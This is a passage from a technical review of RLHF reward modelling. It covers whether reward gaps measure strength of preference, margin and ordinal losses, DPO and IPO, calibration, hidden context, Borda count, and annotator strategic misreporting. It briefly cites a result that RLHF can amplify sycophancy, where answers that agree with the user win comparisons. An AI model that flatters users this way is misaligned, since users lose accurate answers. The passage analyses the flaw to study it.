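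Scores like these are weak evidence that a margin captures how strongly people prefer a response, because a margin can improve scores without that information. In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for role-playing chatbots and set the margin by how much more likely the model was to write the chosen response than the rejected one. They report a 13% improvement over ordinary Bradley-Terry at ranking responses, without using strength labels. But *Skywork-Reward* (2024) tested several losses meant to widen the gap between chosen and rejected scores, and the plain Bradley-Terry loss did better overall than any of them.

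### What the gap means after the change

The regular loss makes σ(gap) match the fraction of annotators who chose A, but the margin loss does not. Suppose nine in ten annotators choose A, and everyone rates their chosen response "much better", so m is always 3. The regular loss gives a gap of 2.2, while the margin loss gives 5.08, for which σ(gap) is 99.4%. If only six in ten choose A, the margin loss gives a gap of 2.32, for which σ(gap) is 91%.

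In both cases the gap is close to m + log(odds − 1), where the odds are those of an annotator choosing A. The gap combines the strength recorded in the label with how consistently annotators chose A, so it doesn't measure either one separately. Training on this gap with a penalty weight β of 1 would multiply the chatbot's odds of producing A in the nine-in-ten pair by about 160 instead of 9.

The scaled loss behaves differently. If everyone uses the same label, the weight cancels and the gap stays at 2.2, whether they all say "slightly better" or all say "much better". The weight matters when the network can't fit every pair and has to favor some, or when the two sides use different labels. If six in ten call A slightly better and four in ten call B much better, the fitted value is

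σ(gap) = (0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3) = 0.33.

The model would then give a preference probability of 33% to a response that 60% of annotators chose. That could be a reasonable score for a developer who wants to give strong preferences more weight, but it is a bad prediction of how often annotators choose the response. A developer who needs both the score and the prediction would have to estimate the preference probability separately.

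### Learning where each label begins

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that none of these losses includes a model of how people assign labels. Engineers pick the margins and weights by hand, and must do so again if the number of labels changes. The same objection applies to a third method, which assigns each label a preference probability (for example, 95% for the strongest and 65% for the weakest) and fits the reward gap to that probability. This method builds in the confusion between strength and probability, because an annotator who says "significantly better" has not said how many other people would agree.

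Their alternative is ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. An annotator perceives the reward gap with some logistic noise and reports the label for the interval in which the perceived value falls. The boundaries between intervals are called thresholds. For a label whose interval runs from a to b,

P(label) = σ(b − gap) − σ(a − gap).

Suppose annotators choose "slightly better" when the perceived difference reaches 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "much better" at 3. With a gap of 2 between the scores, about 27% of annotators would say "much better", 35% "better" and 20% "slightly better". The remaining 18% would call the responses equal or prefer the lower-scored one. The model learns the thresholds together with the scores, so the threshold for "much better" need not be three times the threshold for "slightly better". In this model σ(gap) is again a preference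 probability, the chance that the perceived difference favors A.

Labels that record how much better a response is could help developers distinguish between large and small utility differences that produce the same choice probability. The judge described earlier has two 88% preferences, one from a utility difference of 1 and noise of 0.5, the other from a difference of 4 and noise of 2. If this judge says "much better" whenever the perceived difference exceeds 3, that label would appear 2% of the time on the first comparison and 62% of the time on the second. To use this information, developers would need several labels per comparison and a model in which the noise can vary. Afsharrad and colleagues assume the same noise for every comparison, so their model would fit at least one of these two badly.

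The unit of the score gap is also somewhat arbitrary. The paper proves that if a model can put every training label in the right interval, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss. To stop both from growing forever, the paper adds a penalty on large thresholds, and the weight of that penalty helps determine the size of the gap.

They tested the method with three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks, giving twelve average scores. Their preferred version, with thresholds symmetric around zero, came first in seven. One of the older methods came first in four, and another version of ordinal regression in one. Some leads were tiny (such as 80.7% against 80.5%), and each result comes from a single random seed. The comparisons also leave out the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so they don't show how much a developer gains from using the labels rather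 than ignoring them.

In a separate test on RewardBench, plain Bradley-Terry ranked 433 pairs wrongly and ordinal regression ranked 282 wrongly. The average score gap on a wrongly ranked pair fell from 3.83 to 0.50, which Afsharrad and colleagues present as a large reduction in the severity of errors. The drop in the number of errors is a clear gain, but the smaller gap is harder to interpret because the penalty on thresholds keeps all of the ordinal model's scores small. Dividing each model's average gap on wrongly ranked pairs by its typical gap would give a fairer comparison.

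The most direct test of strength is whether the model can predict the labels. On 448 held-out comparisons with seven possible labels, ordinal regression predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to models they had already trained with the older losses, and the best of these scored 16.1% and 48.7%. These models are a weak baseline. The label frequencies that Wang and colleagues report for this dataset imply that always answering "equal" would score about 22% and 55%, which is better than the older models but worse than ordinal regression, so ordinal regression did learn something about the labels.

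### Asking which preference is stronger

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing an annotator two comparisons, which may come from different prompts, and asking which preference is stronger. The annotator doesn't need to use numbers or graded phrases. For example, they might say that correcting a wrong dose matters more than correcting a spelling mistake. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem does not cover these answers, because they relate one prompt to another.

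Each answer is still ordinal, but several answers together can show how far apart the responses are. Suppose an annotator has three versions of a letter and judges the step from the worst to the middle one equal to the step from the middle one to the best. If the annotator considers correcting the dose as important as replacing the worst letter with the best, then correcting the dose equals two of those steps. Chittepu and colleagues trace the idea to MACBETH, a method from decision analysis that builds numerical scales from qualitative judgments about differences.

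For training, they use the gap of the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(stronger gap − weaker gap).

They hold the weaker gap fixed during each update, since training could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. They also cap it, because the loss can explode if the margins grow without limit.

Their main experiments used a DPO version of this loss on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by language models, with the difference between two scores as a proxy for strength of preference. When the researchers paired preferences at random, the trained model's gaps correlated at 0.36 with these differences, compared with 0.29 for ordinary DPO and 0.34 for DPO with the score differences as margins. A separate reward model scored the trained model's responses above those of ordinary DPO 62.4% of the time. Using the score differences as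 margins gave 61.3%, and giving every pair the same margin of 1 gave 54.9%, so part of the benefit again did not depend on information about strength of preference.

Another version compared every preference with two weaker ones. It chose the better response on 80% of test pairs, compared with 71% for ordinary DPO. But its accuracy did not fall when the researchers replaced the labels with uninformative labels. They acknowledge that the improvement may come mainly from how often each preference appears in the data.

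They then had GPT-4.1 judge which preference was stronger, using 5,000 of the original comparisons. Excluding ties, its answers matched the order of the score differences 75% of the time. The resulting model beat ordinary DPO in 62.2% of comparisons, while DPO with score differences as margins beat it in 56.9%. That model's gaps had a correlation of only 0.14 with the score differences, slightly below the 0.15 for the scaled loss.

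No people took part in these experiments. Chittepu and colleagues cite research in which comparative questions gave more reliable answers than rating scales, but only to motivate their design. Annotators might find comparing two preferences harder than choosing a phrase, because they would have to read four responses and perhaps two prompts. The share of annotators who call one preference stronger also doesn't show how much stronger it is.

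### When "much better" means different things

Labels can be used to compare strength of preference across prompts only if they mean the same thing on every prompt. The HelpSteer2 guidelines, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, tell annotators to choose "much better" if one answer is correct and the other isn't. So annotators would give a 3 whether the incorrect answer has the wrong date for a medieval battle or the wrong dose of a heart drug. The guidelines also call for "much better" when one answer follows all the instructions and the other does not, or when the two differ greatly in readability and formatting.

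An annotator who follows these rules perfectly will record the type of flaw, regardless of its consequences. Stricter rules would probably make annotators more consistent, but would leave even less room for their own sense of what matters. Because 3 is the strongest label, a mistake just bad enough to get a 3 and one a hundred times worse also get the same label, whereas a stated payment could distinguish them.

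Labels for single responses have the same problem. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a training method that marks each response as good, normal or bad, which ties its scores to a fixed scale of quality. Going from bad to good therefore counts as a bigger improvement than going from normal to good. But replacing a bad limerick with a good one counts as much as replacing bad medical advice with good advice.

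The meaning of a label may also change during data collection. Over the course of the Llama 2 project, the share of pairs marked "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply and the share marked "significantly better" fell. *Llama 2* attributes this to better models, whose responses were harder to tell apart. But if annotators judge each pair against the ones they have seen recently, the same difference might be marked "better" in an early batch and "significantly better" in a late one.

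Annotators also use the labels differently. One may reserve "much better" for avoiding dangerous mistakes, while another may use it when a response merely avoids a clumsy paragraph. Ordinal regression can correct for a habit that all annotators share. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every label by one level, the benchmark scores barely changed, because the thresholds moved to compensate. But their model uses the same thresholds for all annotators and prompts, so it can't correct for habits that differ.

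A developer could fit separate thresholds for each annotator, given enough labels from each. But like Whitfill and Slocum's rescaling of payments, this could treat an annotator who cares more about the responses as if they were exaggerating.

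## Near-certain choices and very large reward gaps

The reward gap is hardest to trust when annotators' choices are nearly unanimous, because the gap is the logarithm of the odds. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 98% adds 3.9 to the gap. Raising it from 98% to 99.99% adds another 5.3, for a total of 9.2. At 100% the gap has no upper limit.

Annotators can be unanimous even when the difference between two responses is trivial. If they never pick a letter with a misspelled greeting over one with the greeting spelled correctly, the reward gap between the two letters is infinite, while a wrong dose that 2% of annotators overlook produces a gap of only 3.9.

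Small errors in the probability also change the reward gap more when a choice is nearly certain. An error of one percentage point moves the gap by 0.04 near 50% but by about 0.5 near 98%. For this reason, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* recommends comparing responses that are fairly close in quality.

A few extreme scores can dominate an average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that answers that agree with the user can win nearly all their comparisons with other answers and still have a lower average reward. In a milder example, the other answers all score 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 2.2 and so win 90% of the time, and the tenth scores −20. Agreeing answers then win 81% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is slightly below zero.

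### How DPO loses its restraint

Training includes a penalty meant to keep the model close to its starting point. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty fails when a choice is unanimous, because the reward gap is then infinite. Training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, so an infinite gap makes the odds infinite however large β is.

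In one example, a model starts by producing A and B equally often, and annotators always choose A. DPO trains the model to always produce A, even if the penalty for moving away from its starting behavior is so heavy that the model should hardly have changed.

Real data make this worse, because a comparison with only one label is always unanimous. If the true probability of preferring A is 80%, the single label favors B 20% of the time, and a model that fits this label perfectly would never produce A. Adding labels helps only gradually, since five annotators would still all choose A 33% of the time.

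Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also ran a small simulation with three responses and one label for each pair. A beat B and C, and B beat C. At every penalty weight they tried, DPO converged to always producing A. They warn that DPO also pushes the probability of a response that has never won toward zero. Such responses are likely to be common when there are many possible responses but little data, because some responses then appear only once.

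"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" argues that ordinary RLHF avoids the worst of this problem because developers don't fit the reward model perfectly. Regularization keeps its scores finite, so the penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model and loses this protection, although developers can stop training early. In both cases, the size of the reward gap depends partly on when and how the fitting stopped, which is unrelated to how strongly anyone prefers the response.

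### Optimizing the probability itself

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe a family of training objectives that maximize the average of some function of the preference probability, minus the usual penalty. If the function is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the result is the same as RLHF or DPO. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the probability itself.

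A response's reward under IPO is its average probability of winning against responses from the model that generated the data. In the example with two equally common responses, A ties with itself and always beats B, so its reward is 0.75. B's reward is 0.25, and the gap is 0.5. No gap can exceed 1, however many responses there are.

IPO doesn't need a separate reward model either. For each recorded choice, its loss is

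(h − 1/(2β))²,

where h is the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. DPO's loss for a single choice keeps falling as h grows, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a finite target, which shrinks as the penalty gets heavier.

The table shows both methods with a heavy penalty, β = 10, and a model that starts by producing A and B equally often.

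| Preference probability for A | Bradley-Terry gap | Share of A after DPO | IPO gap | Share of A after IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 53.5% | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| 98% | 3.9 | 59.6% | 0.48 | 51.2% |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 71.5% | 0.50 | 51.2% |
| 100% | no limit | 100% | 0.50 | 51.2% |

IPO keeps reward gaps finite, but it still uses a probability as a measure of value. A response with a spelling mistake that everyone notices loses every time, which gives an IPO gap of 0.50. A response with a wrong dose that is hard to spot may lose only 55% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.05, so the spelling mistake would count ten times as much. IPO also discards information in the one case where the Bradley-Terry gap does measure strength of preference, that of a single judge with constant logistic noise. For that judge, the difference in utility at a preference probability of 99.99% is more than twice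 the difference at 98%, but the IPO gaps are almost equal.

The evidence for IPO in the paper comes from toy problems with two to four responses, and one result is puzzling. Among four responses, the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth 75% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that, at β = 0.1, IPO favors the fourth response and DPO favors the first, and they attribute DPO's choice to the 99% win rate. But if every pair is equally common in the data, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their overall win rate, which puts the fourth at the top. The fourth also has the highest average log-odds, although the first would overtake it if the 99% rose to 99.6%.

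*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reviews some methods that followed IPO and cites a proof by Calandriello and colleagues that minimizing IPO's loss on fresh comparisons finds a Nash equilibrium. Ignoring the penalty, this is a model whose responses no other model can beat more than half the time. The guarantee concerns how often responses win, so a model could satisfy it even if it often wins on trivial differences and occasionally loses on serious ones.

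### Comparing two good responses through a bad one

Near-certain choices also affect predictions about pairs that nobody compared. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example with three options. Suppose A and B are good responses, C is terrible, and annotators compared A and B with C but never with each other.

Suppose C beats B with probability 0.02. If A beats C with probability 0.9999, the Bradley-Terry gap between A and B is 9.21 − 3.89 = 5.32, and the model predicts that 99.5% of annotators would choose A over B. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96%, but their formula gives 99.5%.) If A beats C with probability 0.9801, the gap is almost zero and the prediction is 50%. Lowering the probability that A beats C by about two percentage points therefore lowers the predicted probability that A beats B by nearly fifty.

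Telling these cases apart would take a lot of data. A response that wins 98% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of winning all of its first 50 comparisons. Even a perfect estimate would measure only how often each response loses to a terrible one, which is a strange way to decide which of two good responses is better.

Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit as probabilities approach 0 or 1. It affects any model in which the preference probability is a smooth, symmetric function of a difference in scores, so replacing the logistic curve with a normal one would not remove it. By their formula for the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted probability changes more than twice as fast as the first probability in about 7% of all possible combinations, and more than ten times as fast in 0.3%. These percentages assume that probabilities are spread evenly, which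 real ones often aren't. On 8,552 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B reward model gave 57% of the pairs a probability either below 10% or of at least 90%. A smaller model from OpenAssistant did so for 18%.

To test the effect on language models, they generated artificial preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time. The second beat the third at a rate that varied across datasets from 0% to 100%, in steps of five points. No example compared the first with the third. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with DPO, then asked it 200 times which of two animals it preferred.

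The trained models' preferences jumped from near 0% to near 100% after fairly small changes in the data. Zephyr-7B, another language model, behaved similarly. When the first animal beat the second only 50% of the time, Llama's preferences changed more gradually. The theory predicts this, but some jumps occurred outside the predicted regions. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the models' existing biases or optimization difficulties might be responsible. If so, these could also explain some of the jumps inside those regions.

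### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. Among all the comparisons where it predicts an 80% chance of A, annotators should choose A 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) computes it by sorting predictions into bins, taking the difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averaging these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

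Xu and Kankanhalli's counts allow a rough comparison of two reward models on pairs with a reward gap of at least 2.2, which corresponds to a preference probability of at least 90%. On these pairs, the Nemotron model's preference matched the human label only 69% of the time, compared with 94% for the OpenAssistant model. The same gap therefore corresponded to quite different rates of agreement with human labels. The Nemotron model may be better calibrated to the people whose choices it was trained on, since annotators in another project could have had different instructions or standards.

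When each comparison has only one label, a reward model can estimate what share of annotators would prefer A only by generalizing from similar pairs. If A won in eight of ten similar pairs, a network that treats them alike will give each a reward gap of 1.4, which corresponds to an 80% preference for A. But a network that can distinguish the pairs can lower the loss by memorizing the ten labels, and every gap then grows without limit.

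The size of the gaps depends on how long training lasts. If ordinary gradient descent adjusted each gap separately, a memorized gap would grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Training ten times as long would then add about 2.3 to the gap, enough to raise a predicted preference probability from 90% to about 99%, without any new information about the annotators.

Even reward models trained on the same data and base network can give the same response different scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on top of one frozen language model. The variance of the ten scores for each response ranged from 3 to 14. Some of this variation may be harmless, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores does not change the gaps between them.

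Recent measurements of calibration vary widely:

| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Calibration error on RewardBench | 26.7% for a Qwen-2.5-32B baseline, 10.6% and 5.2% for two versions of its own method |
| *WildReward* | Calibration error on RM-Bench, after rescaling the gaps | Below 3% |
| Thies and colleagues | Calibration and accuracy of many models on RewardBench 2 | Strongly but imperfectly correlated |

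The low figure in *WildReward* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from conversations with users, was measured after a correction. The researchers used half of the test data to fit a curve that converts reward gaps into probabilities, then measured calibration on the other half. Developers could apply the same correction to other reward models. But if the correction multiplies every gap by the same number, it is equivalent to changing β and can't fix gaps that are too large on some comparisons and too small on others.

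These benchmarks mark one response as correct, so they mostly test whether a model's confidence matches its chance of being right, rather than the share of annotators who choose a response. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI judges to match that share, using the average of several annotators' choices as the target for each pair.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley-Terry models on the same pairs, using either the share of annotators who chose each response or only the majority's choice. Majority labels produced larger reward gaps and usually worse calibration. In one case, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.236 with annotator shares and 0.295 with majority labels. The model trained on majority labels picked the preferred response 57% of the time, but its error was higher than the 0.25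 it would have had by always predicting 50%.

Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, its probabilities would reflect only how often annotators choose each response, so the reward gap would still not measure how strongly they prefer one to the other.

### Whether correct order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because its purpose is to find better ones. It doesn't need accurate probabilities, and any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward would work. They compare reward models to image classifiers and similar networks, which people find useful for their accuracy even though they are overconfident.

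This is correct when a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Changing scores of 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2 and 1,000 does not change which one is kept. Sun, Shen and Ton tested their argument in this setting, keeping the best of 500 responses. They trained an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response had won its comparison, without seeing the other response, and used the output as a score. The classifier generally picked better responses than a Bradley-Terry model, although Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

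The argument fails for training with a penalty. Suppose a model starts by producing three responses equally often, their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the penalty's weight β is 1. The best policy produces them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. If the reward model instead gives scores of 0, 1 and 10, the order is still correct, but the best policy produces the third response more than 99.9% of the time. Tuning β can't undo this, because β scales both gaps equally and the reward model has stretched only the second.

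Without a penalty, the best policy would always produce the response with the highest reward, so only the order of the rewards would matter. Developers use a penalty partly because they don't trust the reward model's ranking of responses unlike those it was trained on.

Fang and colleagues have some evidence that the effect of the training labels depends on how the reward model is used. Their models trained on majority labels and on annotator shares were about equally good at picking the best of several responses. When they used the same models in PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, response quality soon declined with majority labels but held up better with annotator shares. They measured quality with another reward model, and the chatbot was small. Quality also declined quickly with a reward model that learned from annotator shares but also predicted a variance for each response,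 so oversized gaps from majority labels can't fully explain the declines.

Knowing the order of the scores is also not enough when training has to trade one prompt against another. Suppose one chatbot's responses to two prompts score 3 and 0, and another's score 2 and 2. The second has the higher average. If every 3 becomes a 10, all the scores stay in the same order, but the first chatbot now has the higher average. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem covers this kind of choice.

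Putting all prompts on a common scale does not show how strong each preference is. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts, then compared the scores with the responses' ranks. The relationship differed between prompts, so the same increase in score could move a response up many places on one prompt and only a few on another. A developer could replace the scores with ranks, but then the same rise in rank would count equally on every prompt, regardless of how much the choice mattered.

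## A mild majority and a strongly affected minority in the college-aid example

When users disagree, a preference probability also fails to show how much each side has at stake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates this with a thought experiment. A company uses RLHF on customer feedback to train an assistant that helps high school students with college admissions. Some comparisons involve information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so the assistant learns to leave the grant out. This is slightly better for most users, but low-income students rely on the information to understand how they can afford college.

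The thought experiment doesn't specify utilities, so the numbers in this table are only illustrative.

| Response | Utility for well-off users (80%) | Utility for low-income users (20%) | Average utility | Share who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | −1 | 10 | 1.2 | 20% |
| Leaves it out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

Bradley-Terry training treats these choices like any other 80% preference. With a penalty weight β of 0.5, as in the earlier example, an assistant that initially mentioned the grant half the time would end up mentioning it 6% of the time, and average utility would fall from 0.6 to 0.07. The assistant would end up mentioning the grant equally rarely whether low-income students gained 1,000 or 0.1 from the information.

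Recruiting more low-income annotators would help less than one might expect. With these utilities, mentioning the grant is better on average once 9% of users have low incomes, but it wins the comparison only when more than half of the annotators have low incomes.

The example assumes that people choose the response that is better for them. If the company hired annotators and asked which response would help students in general, well-off annotators might choose the one about the grant. The example also assumes that everyone gets the same response. An assistant that asked about family income could mention the grant only to the students who need it, which would raise average utility by 2 instead of 1.2.

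### Hidden context

Family income affects which response a user chooses, but the reward model receives only the prompt and the response. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input.

They describe four sources of hidden context. People may want different things, as the students do. Developers may combine data collected for different purposes, for example by asking some annotators for the more helpful response and others for the less harmful one. Annotators may know something the model doesn't, such as what month it is. People also make random mistakes, which count as hidden context because they affect the choice and the model can't see them.

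In their formal model, u(A, z) is the utility of response A when the hidden context is z. The value of z varies at random from one comparison to the next, and the annotator always picks the response with the higher utility for that z, or either one with equal probability if they tie. Leaving ties aside,

P(A chosen over B) = the probability that u(A, z) > u(B, z).

All the randomness in the data therefore comes from hidden context. If z consists of independent, normally distributed errors in judging each response, the result is one of Thurstone's models.

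### Ranking by average win rate

The reward model has to give each response a single score, although the response's utility depends on z. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a response's average probability of being preferred to the alternatives. The term comes from Jean-Charles de Borda's voting rule, which gives each candidate points according to its place in each voter's ranking.

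Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the proof. At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, this condition for response A is

sum over the other responses C of [σ(r(A) − r(C)) − P(A chosen over C)] = 0.

So the model's predicted average win rate for A equals A's actual average win rate, even if the predictions for individual pairs are wrong. Let f(t) be the average win rate the model would predict for a response with score t. Every term in that average rises with t, so f does too. Since f(r(A)) is A's Borda count, a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

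According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation for the win rates already appears in Zermelo's work, and several later writers rediscovered or restated it. Zermelo and these later writers all assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had generated the choices. The proof doesn't need that assumption, so the ranking holds however badly the model fits.

This result requires unlimited data and an independently adjustable score for each response. Real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank A below B even when every annotator prefers A. The ranking also depends on which responses annotators see. If the data contain many paraphrases of one answer, beating that answer counts many times.

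Some developers replace split votes with the majority's choice before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues note that training then ranks responses by how many alternatives they beat by majority vote, a method called the Copeland rule. The size of a losing minority doesn't affect this ranking, whether it is 1% or 49% of annotators.

### Percentile ranks and large stakes

For one person, a response's chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative is its percentile rank in that person's ordering. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this to rewrite the Borda count as an average over hidden contexts:

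Borda count of A = average over z of F_z(u(A, z)).

Here F_z(x) is the share of responses worth less than x to person z, with ties counting half. Average utility is the same formula without F_z.

Suppose a student values five responses at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The responses' percentile ranks are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, so the step from 3 to 10 counts as much as the step from 0 to 1. Raising the 10 to 1,000 would not change any rank.

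The same thing happens more gradually when there are many responses. If one person's utilities for them follow a normal distribution, a response one standard deviation above the average ranks 34 percentile points higher than an average response. Going from two standard deviations above the average to three raises a response's rank by only 2 points. Borda count therefore gives less weight than average utility does to responses that someone finds extremely good or bad.

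But it can still reflect some strength of preference, because a person who cares a lot about the difference between two responses may rank many others between them. Suppose the college assistant has ten possible responses. Well-off users, who make up 80% of users, rank the response that mentions the grant one place below the one that leaves it out. Low-income students, the other 20%, rank the grant response first and the one without it last, nine places apart. The grant response has the higher Borda count, by 0.10, and Bradley-Terry training would score it higher even though it loses the direct comparison 80% to 20%.

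The grant response's win depends on the other eight responses. If low-income students ranked only three of them between the two, the Borda counts would be tied, and with fewer the grant response would lose. A developer could also create nine places of difference by including eight responses that differ only in punctuation, if those students ranked them in between. The number of places between two responses is therefore at best a rough measure of how strongly someone prefers one to the other.

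### When training recovers the order of average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from each response's average utility are independent between responses and follow the same distribution for every response. The distribution can have almost any shape, as long as the difference between two deviations has some probability of falling close to zero on either side.

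This result is reassuring for ordinary mistakes. An annotator who misjudges every response by a random amount of about the same size adds noise but doesn't bias the ranking. However, the result guarantees only the correct order of the responses, not the correct size of the reward gaps between them.

The college-aid example violates the condition because the deviations depend on the response. Leaving the grant out is worth 0 to everyone, so no one deviates from the average. Mentioning it gives a deviation of −2.2 for well-off users and 8.8 for low-income users. Many important disagreements probably look like this, since only a few responses matter much more to one group than to another.

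One might think that training goes wrong here only because the majority prefers the response with lower average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues disprove this with a population in which the majority is right about every pair:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
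| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Response A beats both alternatives with 60% of the vote, and B beats C with 90%. But B has the highest Borda count because of its large margin over C. The best Bradley-Terry fit predicts that 54% of people would choose B over A, but only 40% do. A would rank first if the developer deleted C, the worst of the three responses.

In voting theory, A is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other option head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count can fail to choose such an option and that RLHF inherits this flaw. Xing's example of uneven attention had almost the same percentages, but its annotators agreed about the value of every response. The developer therefore can't tell from the percentages whether people disagree or overlook some differences.

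No other way of fitting the choices would solve the problem in general. To prove this, Siththaranjan and colleagues compare two populations in which response A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average utility is 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average utility is −1. Both populations choose B half the time. Any method that learns only from these choices must rank A and B the same way for both, so it is wrong about at least one population, however much data it has.

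This resembles Whitfill and Slocum's theorem about the hospital and the stationery company, where the missing information was how much one prompt matters compared with another. In the college-aid example, the problem arises with a single prompt and two responses because the comparisons don't show how much one person's gain matters compared with another's loss. Halpern and colleagues note that noisy choices don't generally remove the problem, and that two comparisons per annotator can reveal the mix of preferences in a population if utilities have a suitable structure. With only two responses and no noise, as in this example, a second comparison would only repeat the first.

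Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that developers should not treat learned scores as average utilities. To detect where hidden context matters, they propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of scores.

### Why annotators might misreport their preferences

Borda count rewards some kinds of dishonesty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* has an example with fifteen people and four options, which could be four responses to a prompt. Each person's favorite gets four points, the next gets three, and so on.

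| Number of people | Honest ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | Y, X, Z, W |
| 6 | X, Z, W, Y |
| 8 | Z, X, Y, W |

Z wins with 52 points, and X has 51. The one person who ranks Y first prefers X to Z, and can make X win by 52 to 51 by submitting the ranking X, Y, W, Z. With pairwise choices, this person would have to lie in two comparisons, choosing X over Y and W over Z. Their choice of X over Z would still be honest, so a developer who checked only that comparison would find nothing wrong.

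In the ten-response version of the college-aid example, low-income students who would honestly rank the response without the grant in the middle could gain influence by moving it to the bottom. But well-off users could do the same to the response about the grant. If everyone exaggerated, 80% of users would rank the grant response last, and it would lose again. The number of places between two responses would then carry no information about strength of preference.

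Changing the voting rule would not remove the incentive to lie altogether. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the encyclopedia also describes, covers every rule that picks one winner from people's rankings, whatever those rankings are, when at least three options can win. Any such rule either gives someone a reason to lie in some situation or always follows the same person's ranking. The theorem does not apply to majority voting between two options, so people had no reason to lie when the assistant had just two responses.

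Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied two RLHF methods designed for annotators who disagree and found that both can reward lying. In the worst case, a single annotator can bring the average utility of one method close to zero by pretending to care about a feature of the responses that doesn't matter to anyone. They also prove that a method that never rewards lying may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average utility when there are k annotators.

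These are worst cases, and a successful liar needs to know a good deal about how others will choose. An annotator paid by the hour to judge thousands of unrelated responses has little reason to lie. An organized group voting on a public website that compares chatbots has more reason to do so and a better chance of affecting the result.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, examine methods that remove the benefit of exaggerating. One holds a separate vote on each question and counts only the direction of each person's preference. Another follows the preference of one randomly chosen user. In the college-aid example, voting would leave the grant out. Choosing a user at random would include it 20% of the time and raise average utility by 0.24, compared with 1.2 for always including it.

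Both methods discourage exaggeration by leaving out how much more one person cares than another, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to train on strength of preference. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators had little to gain by inflating the payments they stated, but users would have a reason to inflate theirs if they knew that larger numbers would change their chatbot's behavior.

### The case for discounting extreme preferences

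Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be "quite dangerous", and they don't claim that average utility is always the better goal.

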